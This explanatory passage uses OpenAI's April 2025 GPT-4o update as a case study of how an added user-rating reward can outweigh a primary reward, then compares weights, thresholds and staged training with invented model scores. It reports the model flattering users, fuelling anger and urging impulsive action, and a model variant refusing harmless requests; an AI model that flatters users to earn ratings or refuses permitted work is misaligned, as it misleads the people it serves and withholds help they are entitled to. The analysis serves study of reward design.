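OpenAI's April 2025 update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT shows what can happen when a developer adds a reward to an existing mixture. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were aimed too much at pleasing users. As well as flattering users, it confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout.

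OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights or the formula for combining the rewards, so the exact mechanism is uncertain.

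In a weighted sum, an added reward can have this effect even if the primary weight stays the same. Suppose, with invented figures, that a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a weight of 1 on the primary reward and w on the ratings, the totals are 0.8 + 0.4w for the frank answer and 0.6 + 0.9w for the flattering one. The flattering answer has the higher total when w exceeds 0.4.

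A plot of OpenAI's scores would probably have made the update look good. Offline evaluations were generally positive, and most users in a small trial seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required before release tracked sycophancy, so the plot would have had no axis for this harmful quality. The trial was not an independent check on the new reward, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to please users could do well on both the reward and the trial.

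In the invented example, suppose the developer retrains model C with users' ratings as an extra reward. The new version scores 82 for helpfulness instead of 80, and its other three scores stay the same because none of the tests measures flattery. The new version dominates C, so a developer who removes dominated models from the plot would delete C. If the developer added a test of resistance to flattery, on which C scored 85 and the new version 50, neither would dominate the other and the plot would show the trade-off.

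OpenAI's one warning came from its expert testers, some of whom felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company gave more weight to the positive test results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Testers' comments can't be plotted on a numerical axis, but a developer could add them as a note to the model's line on a plot.

It was also hard to see in advance how the changes would interact. The update changed how feedback, memory and fresher data were used, among other things, and OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually. Three changes can be switched on or off in eight combinations. A plot of all eight could show which changes caused a problem together, but it would again have required a measure of sycophancy.

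After the incident, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and could block a release over a behavioural problem even when other measures looked good. This makes acceptable behaviour a minimum requirement that a higher score elsewhere can't offset. OpenAI's shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the company planned to change its training methods to steer the model away from sycophancy. It also points out that a single default personality can't suit all 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week, which is an argument for a portfolio of models or settings.

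### Weights, thresholds and stages compared

The table below uses the eight invented models to show how a minimum level differs from a switching rule. The middle column gives the most helpful model that reaches the minimum for harmlessness. The last column applies a rule like Meta's, which scores a model by its harmlessness if that is below the minimum and by its helpfulness otherwise. Meta applied its rule to individual answers, so applying it to average scores is a simplification.

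| Minimum harmlessness | Most helpful model that passes | First under the switching rule |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | B | B, with 86 |
| 70 | C | C, with 80 |
| 75 | D | C and D tie, with 74 |
| 85 | E | D, with 82 |

With a minimum of 60, both methods select B, which no positive weights can select. With a minimum of 85, the switching rule ranks D first even though D falls below the minimum, because D's harmlessness score of 82 is higher than E's helpfulness score of 66. A developer can avoid this by keeping the minimum low, as Meta did, or by giving every failing answer a lower reward than any passing one.

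Fixed weights let a large enough gain on one objective make up for any loss on another. That is reasonable for helpfulness and coherence, but many people would object if gains elsewhere could make up for giving dangerous help. A threshold prevents this by setting a minimum score that gains on other objectives can't offset, but it ignores improvements above that minimum and is sensitive to noise near it.

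Training in separate stages involves no explicit exchange rate between objectives, so the developer has no number to adjust. Wang and colleagues, for instance, trained first on pairs chosen for helpfulness and then on pairs chosen by the goodness score. When Mu and colleagues skipped the initial training on examples of ideal answers, the model was safe but refused more harmless requests. When they kept those examples but left out the rule-based reward, safety improved less. They describe the resulting models as lying in different regions of the Pareto front, so adding or removing a stage can shift the balance much as changing a weight does. But a later stage may undo part of an earlier one.

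These developers worked with different models, data and tests, so their results don't show which method is best. A developer could also combine the methods, for example by using fixed weights for helpfulness and honesty, applying them only to answers above a safety threshold, and setting a separate minimum for the finished model.

### Which charts the developers used

Developers have used few charts in their published explanations of these weights and thresholds. Meta supported its threshold with figures for how many unsafe answers it caught. Mu and colleagues used histograms and the rate of ranking errors, and Wang and colleagues relied on a benchmark. None of them mentioned using a parallel-coordinate plot or grouping candidate models. Wang and colleagues did use clustering, but to sort prompts into about 1,000 topics so that the training data would be varied.

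None of these accounts describes a developer using parallel-coordinate plots or clustering to set the reward weights of a deployed language model. They cover only a handful of projects, so they can't establish what is usual across the industry, and developers may use these methods without reporting it. OpenAI, for example, says in its account of the GPT-4o update that the relative weighting of the reward signals shapes the final model's behaviour, but doesn't give the weights or explain how it chose them.
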